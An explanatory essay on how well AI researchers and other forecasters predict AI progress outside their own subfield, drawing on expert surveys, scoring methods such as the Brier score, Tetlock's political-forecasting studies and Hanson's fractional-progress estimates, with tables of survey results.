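# How accurately AI researchers forecast progress outside their own subfield

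## What it means to forecast outside one's own field

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Policymakers and companies want such estimates and mostly turn to AI researchers for them. AI is more a collection of research areas than a single subject. Computer vision deals with images, natural language processing with text, and robotics with machines that handle physical objects. Each of these subfields has its own problems, publications and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems on which researchers score their systems. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most AI forecasts concern one of these subfields and not the broad aim of the field.

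A forecast is in-field if it concerns the area in which the forecaster does research, and out-of-field otherwise. A researcher who answers more than a few questions about AI will soon be forecasting out-of-field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Each respondent judged four of 39 tasks, which ranged from folding laundry and wiring a new house to writing a convincing Taylor Swift song and proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. All four could easily be unrelated to the respondent's own work.

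### Three distances

A forecast can be slightly or far outside one's own field. A vision researcher who predicts how language models will improve has moved from one AI subfield to another. The researcher already knows the mathematics, the hardware and often the network designs, but may lack a feel for which language benchmarks are close to being solved and which remain unsolved after years of effort.

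A machine-learning researcher who predicts what AI will do in radiology is making a forecast about a field that uses AI. The researcher may know exactly how an image classifier works but have only a rough idea of what radiologists do besides read scans. A virologist who predicts how a language model will score on a virology test works in another science and is making a forecast about AI. The virologist knows the subject of the test, but how quickly models improve is outside their field.

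Most scored forecasts come from people in the virologist's position or from studies that compare whole professions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe one of the largest such efforts, a monthly survey in which 339 experts had taken part by its third round. They sort these experts into computer scientists (76), AI industry staff (76), economists (68) and policy specialists (119). This grouping shows that the four professions make similar forecasts, but it doesn't separate vision researchers from language researchers, so it cannot show whether either group does worse on the other's subject. Evidence on forecasting across AI subfields is scarce, and evidence on forecasting across more distant fields applies to it only by analogy.

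### Pace and generality

A forecaster can be wrong about pace, meaning when models reach a given score or ability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when large language models would reach several abilities that might raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Both groups expected this to take until 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. But models reached some of the abilities within months of the survey. OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses troubleshooting problems.

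Forecasters can also be wrong about generality, which is how far success on one task carries over to other tasks or to practical work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute had people predict the result of a randomised controlled trial of laboratory skills. One arm of the trial had the internet, and the other had the internet and a language model. The median virologist predicted success rates of 30% with the internet alone and 40% with the model added. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on other subjects, predicted 8% and 16%, which was much closer to the result. Both groups expected the model to help more than it did. The institute warns that the samples were small. A good part of the virologists' error was in the internet-only figure, which concerns their own field and involves no AI.

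Forecasters erred in opposite directions in these two cases. Models did well on the test years earlier than forecasters expected, but were less useful in the laboratory. A prediction such as "AI will make laboratory work much easier by 2028" combines a guess about pace with a guess about generality, and it can come true because the errors in the two guesses cancel out. The outcome therefore wouldn't show which of the two, if either, the forecaster understood.

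### Questions that can be scored

A forecast can be checked only if someone can look up the answer. A question is resolvable if its wording fixes in advance what counts as each outcome, and it resolves when the outcome is known. Many questions about AI don't meet this requirement. Grace and colleagues asked when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. An outsider cannot observe what a laboratory could have done but did not try. Murphy and colleagues instead ask for a number that anyone can check, the highest score that any AI model will have achieved by a given date on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days.

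Such questions are hard to write clearly. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one, on the use of AI in school lessons, because so many panellists had misread it. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and one of their co-authors, says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a badly defined question may get "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The problem is worse when people forecast outside their own subfield, because they have only the wording to go on, whereas people within the subfield tend to share an understanding of what "solving" a benchmark means.

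A forecast for 2047 cannot be scored for two decades, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Murphy and colleagues mix near and far dates, hoping that short-range accuracy will help identify whose long-range views to believe. Whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy is an empirical question.

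For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster gives a probability, say 30%. For a date, the questioner can name a year and ask for the probability that the event will have happened by then, or name a probability and ask for the year. A forecaster with a consistent view should give matching answers either way, but in practice the format matters a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked each half of their sample one version of the question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), their term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 34 years when the question fixed the years, and in 17 when it fixed the probabilities. Comparing two groups of researchers who answered in different formats therefore can't separate differences in their views from the effect of the format.

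When the answer is a quantity, the forecaster gives quantiles. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below the 25th percentile and an even chance of falling below the 50th, or median. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts' median answers were 9% for the 25th percentile, 18% for the 50th and 28% for the 75th. The spread between a person's lowest and highest quantiles shows how unsure that person is, which a single best guess would not show.

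### Scores, bias and baselines

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one researcher gives a language model a 20% chance of passing a test by the end of the year, and another gives it 60%. If the model passes, the first researcher scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the model fails, they score 0.04 and 0.36.

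Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so organisers can safely tie prizes to the score. Someone who believes 60%, for example, can expect 0.24 by saying so (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36), and a worse 0.40 by rounding up to certainty. Some studies use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no" and so doubles every figure here. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the project, a large forecasting experiment of the early 2010s, used that version.

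A single score is weak evidence of skill, since a researcher who gave a 20% chance to something that then happened may have been sensible and unlucky. Many questions are needed to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. For quantile forecasts, about half of all outcomes should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which events will happen. For example, if 30% of the events on a list occur, a person who answers "30%" to every question is perfectly calibrated.

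It also matters whether the errors are random or biased. Random error scatters forecasts on both sides of the truth, while bias pushes them all to one side. In the work of Murphy and colleagues, about half of the total variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. If out-of-field forecasters are only noisier than specialists, an aggregate forecast (one forecast made from many, usually their median) cancels much of the noise. If they share a bias, for instance because they all read the same out-of-date account of a neighbouring subfield, adding more forecasters like them will not remove it.

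Even an average score over hundreds of questions is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers post forecasts, faced the complaint that its record on yes-or-no AI questions was close to chance. It replied, in part, that its Brier score of 0.207 was clearly better than chance. This is true in the sense that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. But if 30% of the events on a list happened, answering 30% every time scores 0.21. If only 5% happened, answering 5% every time scores below 0.05, so a forecaster can get an excellent score without any insight.

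A forecaster's score needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the score of a mechanical forecast on the same questions. The mechanical forecast can be that nothing will change or that the trend will continue. Neither is easy to beat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest held in 2022, failed to beat either kind of baseline. When researchers from two subfields have answered different questions, a fair comparison also has to adjust for question difficulty and correlated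 outcomes.

### Domain experts and superforecasters

Domain experts are one of two groups that recur in studies of forecasting accuracy. Organisers choose them for their knowledge of the subject. Murphy and colleagues drew their computer scientists from the most-cited authors in AI and from researchers who wrote top-rated papers at leading conferences. They found industry staff through the contributor lists of frontier models and the payrolls of well-funded AI companies. None of these participants had to show that they had made accurate predictions before. Grace and colleagues likewise say that their own respondents are experts in AI research with no known unusual skill at forecasting.

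Superforecasters are selected for their forecasting accuracy rather than their expertise in a subject. The name dates from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online to answer the agency's mostly geopolitical questions, and each year gave the title to the most accurate 2%. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the project selected them solely by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and included more than 100 questions. The operators of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, now also add a few of its best performers to the pool.

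Superforecasters built their records mainly on questions about world politics, and for most of them any question about AI is outside their field. Comparing them with experts is therefore a useful test of how far general skill can replace subject knowledge, but it is imperfect because the groups differ in more than knowledge. In the first three rounds that Murphy and colleagues report, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, the extra time may be part of the reason.

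Mayland describes how he spent his time on one question, about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. He first checked whether the official definition of the required level of automation might change and whether every company would publish its figures. Then he took the starting value, 0.27% at the end of 2024, and looked for a growth rate. Company figures and a bank's analysis suggested that the share was doubling each year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He weighed manufacturing limits, regulation and the chance of a serious accident, but still submitted exactly those figures as his medians, so his forecast was in effect a trend baseline. The median expert on the panel forecast 7.3% for 2027.

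On another question, he put the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027 at almost zero because of an administrative rule. The institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution.

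## Three views on whose forecasts to trust

Mayland's two forecasts used a growth rate and an administrative rule, and required little knowledge of cars or mathematics. People who study forecasting disagree about how well this kind of reasoning works. Some think specialists know things about their subject that trend lines leave out. Others think a practised forecaster with a trend line will usually do as well as the specialist, or better. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, thinks researchers can say fairly accurately how far their own subfield has come, but that their forecasts for AI as a whole deserve little trust.

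### Subject knowledge that does not travel

Specialists who train language models see drafts, failed experiments and unannounced results months before publication, and any summary that a vision researcher or a biologist might read comes out later still. Outsiders therefore forecast from outdated information, and if the field is speeding up, they will predict later dates for milestones than they should.

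Specialists also know which obstacles are real. If a language model can't count the letters in a word, a language researcher may know that the model receives its text in chunks of several letters, which makes the failure weak evidence about its reasoning. A vision researcher may mistake the same failure for a deep limit and forecast dates that are too late. Outsiders can also miss obstacles. Someone who watches a video of a robot folding a shirt may not know that the robot had practised on that shirt and that table, and so may forecast dates that are too early, especially for practical use.

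Grace and colleagues defend a mild version of this view. They write that AI researchers' familiarity with the technology, and experience of how it has advanced, put them "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses". But they also list signs that these researchers are not accurate forecasters. The respondents disagreed so widely that many of them must be far from the truth, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. For example, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines that could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, though they note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science.

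People who trust specialists can reply that the survey largely records out-of-field forecasts, which they would expect to be poor. Hardly anyone in the sample does research on surgery or shop work, and "every task" lies mostly outside any respondent's field. A better test would compare each respondent's answers on tasks close to their own work with their answers on distant ones.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports an earlier round of the survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked why anyone should think AI experts can foresee AI progress. Their first reason for optimism was that long-run progress in many technologies has been regular, as have scores in game playing, computer vision and a standard class of logic problems. Their second was that the survey averaged many forecasts. Neither is a reason to prefer specialists, because anyone can extend a published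 trend, and averaging improves other groups' forecasts too.

Better evidence that subject knowledge can help comes from world politics. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked how likely various borders were to change. Some forecasters specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The specialists were more accurate on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 for the generalists. On borders the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference too small to matter.

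The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons came mostly from distinguishing countries that would acquire them from those that would not. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a companion article, the advantage also grew with longer forecasts. At 25 years, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89 on a measure of how well forecasters ranked countries. A score of 1 means that every country whose nuclear status changed was ranked above every country whose status did not, and 0.5 means that the ranking was no better than chance. This result supports the subject-knowledge view because it suggests that specialists understood something lasting about why states build bombs.

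The samples were tiny, though. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 counted as nuclear specialists, and 11 of the 34 in 1997. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. They also show how easily one event could have reversed part of the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out in that decade. A breakthrough that insiders had dismissed would similarly reverse part of a ranking of AI forecasters.

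Tetlock and colleagues also used the nuclear forecasts to test whether specialists exaggerate a danger that makes their own expertise more important. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons overestimated the danger less than generalists did, though the researchers had expected them to exaggerate it. When specialists gave a change more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

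A professional stake could push an AI researcher's forecasts earlier or later. A researcher who wants funding has reason to promise quick results, but one who is proud of a difficult craft has reason to think machines will master it last. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers. Respondents may know better than anyone how hard that work is, or they may, like most people, see the difficulty of their own job more clearly than that of other people's jobs.

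### Forecasting skill and extrapolation

If knowledge of a subject made people good at forecasting it, experts would do better inside their specialty than outside it. Tetlock tested this in the project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The project collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to a later article, *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The experts typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for 12 years on average. Tetlock asked them about events inside and outside their specialties, mostly one to five years ahead.

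Each question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would fall below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. He compared the experts with several rivals, including a "chimp" that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, a set of simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

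The experts barely beat the chimp, lost to the simple rules, and lost by much more to statistical models. Forecasting in their own specialty made them more confident but not more accurate. A chart from the book, discussed by the Tow Center, a journalism institute, shows that events to which experts gave a 60% chance happened about 40% of the time. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's *New Yorker* review, quotes Tetlock's summary: "We reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly."

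Tetlock's phrase describes diminishing returns to knowledge. The undergraduates did far worse than the experts, so a moderate amount of knowledge improved forecasts a lot, while more knowledge beyond that improved them little. If the same is true in AI, a vision researcher would forecast language models almost as well as a specialist, because anyone trained in machine learning already has that moderate amount of knowledge. A virologist or an economist could still lack it. Poor AI forecasts by biologists would then be weak evidence about how well vision researchers forecast language models.

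People who favour general skill attribute the specialists' poor results to their choice of comparison class, the set of past cases from which a forecast starts. A specialist on a country starts with its parties, its debts and the disputes among its generals, and can build a persuasive story about why this year will be different. An outsider who knows none of this asks how often governments fall in a typical year, and often makes a better forecast despite ignoring nearly all the detail about the country. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that has summarised the book, reports that forecasters in general overestimated the probability of change, and that experts did so more than the others.

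A long-held story can also make a specialist slow to notice real change. In a seminar published by Edge (2015), a website for discussion among scientists, one speaker cited John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who recalled that analysts new to the East Germany case were the quickest to see that the country was disintegrating and the veterans were the slowest. This is only an anecdote, and it doesn't fit well with the finding that experts expect too much change. But in both cases the specialist relied on a detailed story where a forecaster with a simpler method would have looked at the numbers or the news.

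Thinking style did correlate with accuracy among Tetlock's experts. He called those who explained everything through one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many small ones foxes. Foxes were more accurate and better at changing their minds. When events surprised them, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, while hedgehogs moved 19%. According to CXO Advisory, people who forecast well in their own area also forecast well in others. If so, forecasting skill carries over to new subjects in a way that knowledge of a single subject, such as Hungarian politics, does not.

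Still, Tetlock's results are easy to overstate. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose objection Collins reports, argues that Tetlock made the test unfair by asking hard questions with narrow answers and including no foolish options that people could show knowledge by rejecting. Tetlock himself disagrees with the popular conclusion that experts are useless. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he calls using his book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

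His later work with superforecasters also didn't cleanly separate skill from knowledge. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit their team's success partly to finding talented people and training them in probability, but they add that the better forecasters also knew more about politics. Most educated adults have gained a working knowledge of elections and wars from decades of news, but far fewer knew as much about machine learning when these tournaments took place. The generalists may therefore have known more about politics than they would have about AI.

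The tournament questions also differed from questions about AI. Those in the 2011–2015 tournament, as AI Impacts notes, mostly concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. An AI milestone may be many years off and have no precedent, and it is unclear what to compare it with. An outside forecaster who compares it with claims since the 1950s that human-level AI is near will expect another disappointment, but the same forecaster will expect models to reach it soon if they compare it with benchmarks on which scores are rising steeply. Choosing between these comparisons takes some knowledge of AI.

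### When expert intuition deserves trust

Psychologists had a similar argument about professional judgement in general. Gary Klein studied fire commanders and nurses and admired what experienced people could see at a glance, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

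They describe intuition as recognition. A nurse in a ward for newborns senses that a baby is falling ill, sometimes before a blood test confirms it, because she has seen the same signs in other babies. Such a feeling is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to have signs to learn and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because if public information could predict a share price, the price would already reflect it. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, since people who lack skill can feel just as sure.

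Kahneman and Klein took Tetlock's results to show that long-term political forecasting fails the first condition completely. They argued that history is too complex for anyone to forecast. That claim now looks too strong, because the nuclear specialists beat the generalists on 25-year forecasts. This suggests that at least one area of world politics had signs that a knowledgeable person could recognize in advance.

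AI research partly meets the first condition. The steady trends that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues cite are a form of regularity, but a new method can break a trend, and what people learned from it then no longer applies. Kahneman and Klein mention earlier research which found that expertise develops less readily where the subject matter changes, as it does in AI.

How quickly researchers get feedback depends on the forecast. A researcher who guesses that a change to the training method will raise a model's score may find out within days. A guess about next year's best score on a benchmark takes a year to check, and few people write such guesses down. Researchers get almost no feedback on longer forecasts. The respondents in the 2023 survey had worked in their area for a median of five years, so the typical respondent could not yet have seen a ten-year forecast come due. Even when the forecast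 date arrives, the result may be unclear, because people argue about whether a system has "really" done the task.

Researchers are likely to have what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, which is skill at some parts of a job but not at others that look similar. Their example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will prosper but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a language researcher may be excellent at choosing the next experiment but have no special skill at predicting what models will do in 2035. Being good at the first can make the researcher too confident about the second. In a neighbouring subfield, the researcher may not even be good at choosing experiments, because they have had no practice there.

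These conditions apply to snap judgements, not to forecasts that a researcher works out from data. For those, Kahneman and Klein's evidence favours using a formula when the available cues predict the outcome only weakly. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in eight. Formulas do better mainly because they always give the same answer to the same facts. But a formula also needs a supply of similar past cases and a world that won't change enough to make it obsolete. A formula that replaces a loan officer has both, while one that extrapolates from an 18-month-old benchmark has neither.

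### Hanson's argument

Hanson would ask researchers how much progress they have seen and calculate a forecast from their answers. The idea came to him at a conference on probability in AI, 21 years after he had presented at one of the field's main meetings. In Hanson (2012), *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that over two decades, work in his old area had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, with no sign of acceleration. Colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed, and he began asking senior people in other subfields for their estimates.

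Hanson then assumes that the pace will hold. A subfield that covers 10% of the distance in 20 years needs another 180 years for the remaining 90%. One that covers 5% in that time needs another 380. He states his conclusion more loosely, as at least a century and maybe a great many centuries. He calls this an outside view because it projects the past pace forward and leaves out arguments for why the next decades should differ.

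He insists that respondents judge their field as people conceived it 20 years earlier, so that the problems it failed to solve still count. Researchers redefine fields around whatever worked. If "computer vision" comes to mean the problems that vision systems can now solve, and the unsolved ones go by another name, progress will look enormous.

The method draws on what researchers know first-hand. Someone who has spent 20 years on machine translation knows which problems people were stuck on at the beginning and which of them remain. They don't have to guess about the future or know about other subfields. Forecasting AI as a whole requires both, and Hanson thinks impressive demonstrations mislead people who try it. He gives himself as an example. In 1983 he was a physics student who read about new AI systems, concluded that machines would soon out-think people, and left for Silicon Valley.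 He says in TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that he was wrong, and that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He concludes, "We are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He made his 1983 forecast from outside the field and expected progress too soon, whereas one would expect an outsider whose main handicap was late news to predict it too late.

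Hanson's remark about distances is a problem for his own method. To say that a field has come 5% of the way, a researcher must know where it started, where it is now and how far it still has to go. A researcher can draw on memory for the first two, but the third requires a judgement about unsolved problems, which Hanson thinks people make badly. Small changes in that judgement greatly change the forecast. Putting progress at 20% instead of 5% cuts the implied wait from 380 years to 80.

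In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he doubts that AI progress will be "lumpy", meaning that a few big advances would account for most of it. If he is wrong, extrapolating from 20 slow years is a poor way to predict the next 20. OpenAI's o3 matched leading virologists on written laboratory problems only 13 years after Hanson's post. That is hard to reconcile with centuries of steady progress in language, although one test doesn't establish human-level ability.

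The subfields' dates also have to be combined into one forecast. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* points out that the extrapolation treats human-level AI as arriving when the median subfield reaches human level. A few subfields might be enough, or the most important ones may not exist yet. The sample was also casual, and Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, describes it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress".

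One piece of evidence favours Hanson's suspicion that forecasts for the whole of AI owe little to in-field experience. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 machine-learning sample with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that asked almost the same question about HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance was 2065 among roboticists, 2061 among other AI experts and 2057 in the machine-learning sample. Robotics had by then progressed much more slowly than machine learning, and Hanson's two robotics respondents put its progress over 20 years at 5% or less. If roboticists had based their forecasts for AI as a whole on their own field's record, one would expect a larger gap. Researchers from different subfields seem to have drawn on a shared picture of AI's future.

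The three views differ most over forecasts people make outside their own field, both in how large the errors should be and in their likely direction.

| View | In-field errors | Out-of-field errors | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge matters and does not travel | Small, with no steady direction | Larger. Too late where news spreads slowly, too early where obstacles are hard to see | Outsiders match specialists on the specialists' own subject |
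| Forecasting skill and extrapolation matter more | About as large as out-of-field errors, with more overconfidence and a lean towards too much change | Small for skilled forecasters who start from a trend, large for everyone else | Specialists beat both skilled generalists and a simple trend |
| Researchers know their subfield's past but not the future of AI (Hanson) | Small for past progress, and for future progress if the past pace is extended | Too early, above all for AI as a whole | Progress overtakes the dates that in-field estimates imply, or AI-wide forecasts prove too late |

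## Do researchers expect slower progress in their own subfield than in AI as a whole?

Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson collected estimates from about 15 AI experts, each with at least 20 years in their area, of how far that area had progressed towards human-level ability in 20 years. Some also told him whether progress had sped up or slowed down. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, and eight of them appear below. The last column extends that pace into the future, as Hanson does.

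| Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years remaining at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell (2012) | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan (2012) | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall (2013) | Computer-assisted training | 1% | Not recorded | 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie (2013) | Natural language processing | 20% | Not recorded | 80 |
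| Aaron Dollar (2014) | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Francesca Rossi (2015) | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Henry Kautz (2016) | Constraint satisfaction | Over 100% | Not recorded | None |

Twelve of the 15 estimates on the full list are 10% or lower. The exceptions are Cardie's 20% for language and two estimates for constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in timetabling. Kautz thought computers were already better than people at it, and Boi Faltings thought they had been for 20 years.

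Progress can vary a lot within a subfield, and a single percentage doesn't show this. Peter Norvig, the textbook author, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years. He thought computers had far surpassed people at finding a relevant page but still had a long way to go in answering deeper questions. AI Impacts found it hard to fit his answer into its list.

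### How acceleration changes the date

If covering a share *f* of the distance to human-level ability took *t* years, covering the rest at the same pace would take *t*/*f* − *t* years. AI Impacts applied this formula to all of Hanson's usable answers and found a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which puts human-level ability in 2392.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. Suppose a researcher reports 10% in 20 years, with twice as much progress in the second decade as in the first. At a constant pace, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. But the first decade covered 3.3% of the distance and the second 6.7%. If the pace keeps doubling every decade, the next two decades cover 13.3% and 26.7%, and the remaining half takes a little over nine years, for a total of about 29 years. If the pace stays at 6.7% per decade, the wait is 135 years. The researcher's answers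 are consistent with both scenarios because they describe only past progress.

Hanson recorded whether nine of his respondents had seen the pace of progress change. Four had seen progress speed up, three had seen no change and two had seen it slow down. The four who had seen it speed up all answered in 2014 or later, when neural networks were spreading through the field.

A wait of 372 years is much longer than AI researchers predicted in surveys about AI as a whole, where estimates at the time were around 2060. Hanson didn't ask his respondents for a date for AI as a whole, so we can't tell from his list whether the same people expected slower progress in their own subfield than in others. The philosopher Margaret Boden, who didn't answer for a particular subfield, estimated 5%, in line with most of the specialists.

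### The same question in a larger survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, in the first of its four surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers write to every author they can reach from a set of leading publication venues and pay people to take part. They keep the invitation vague about the topic so that people with strong opinions about AI are not especially likely to respond. To fit in more questions, they show most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, which is why only 111 of the 352 participants in 2016 answered the question about progress in their own area.

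Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had spent there. They then estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Hanson had fixed the period at 20 years, but here it varied by respondent. AI Impacts dropped answers of 100% or more and extrapolated the remaining 107 at a constant pace.

| Group | Number of answers | Median years from 2020 to human level | Implied year |
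|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Named machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Named a narrow subfield | 70 | 44 | 2064 |
| Under 10 years in their area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

In the same survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents directly how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI. Their median answer was 40 years from 2016, or 2056, the same date implied by the whole sample's estimates for their own areas. The exact match is partly luck, since other ways of asking about HLMI gave different dates.

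People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied an earlier date for reaching human level than those who answered for its subfields. These answers seem contradictory if the whole field reaches human level only when every subfield does. For example, if three subfields get there in 2040, 2064 and 2090, the whole field can't get there before 2090.

The contradiction disappears if the people who wrote down "machine learning" weren't thinking of tasks like grasping a cup or holding a conversation. AI Impacts defined the goal as human-level ability "at the tasks studied in this area", and someone who designs general learning methods may have had in mind standard test problems, which don't include such tasks. In that case, the broad answers concern a different and perhaps easier goal.

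It is also possible that no respondent held inconsistent views, because each named only one area and the 12-year gap is therefore between different people. Those who named "deep learning" in 2016 may well have been newer to their area than those who named "robotics", and experience made far more difference than breadth. Researchers with under ten years in their area implied 2044, while those with ten or more implied 2106. Even a modest difference in experience between the broad and narrow groups could therefore produce the whole gap. AI Impacts doesn't break the results down by breadth and experience together, which would show whether it did.

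Experience matters partly because of how the calculation works. If two people say their area has covered 20% of the distance, but one started five years ago and the other 25, the calculated time remaining is 20 years for the first and 100 for the second. If people choose a round number without thinking hard about their starting date, those with more experience will get longer forecasts even if everyone agrees about where the field stands.

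AI Impacts suggests two other reasons why newcomers report faster progress than veterans. Progress may have come mostly in recent years, so newcomers have seen only the fast part, while veterans average it with the slow part. About two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there. The second possible reason is that newcomers overrate the progress they have witnessed. Which explanation is right matters for forecasting. The newcomers' pace is a better guide to future progress than the veterans' if the fast years continue, but not if they were a burst.

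The samples are too small for precise estimates, and the figure of 142 years comes from only eight people. The counts also contain a mistake. The broad and narrow groups add up to 139 answers, but AI Impacts says it used 107, which is what the experience groups add up to. Since 69 appears in both pairs of groups, someone may have copied it from one to the other. If 70 narrow answers is right, only 37 people can have given broad ones. The 12-year gap is weak evidence until someone recounts the answers.

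Seniority also explains part of the gap between the 2016 survey and Hanson's list, but even the survey's eight veterans implied 142 years, compared with 372 for Hanson's experts. Hanson had included older branches of AI, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which no one in the 2016 sample named. Asking only veterans also over-represents slow subfields, because researchers tend to leave a problem once computers can solve it, so those who stay in an area for 20 years are more likely to be working on something unsolved.

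### Forecasts for AI as a whole since 2016

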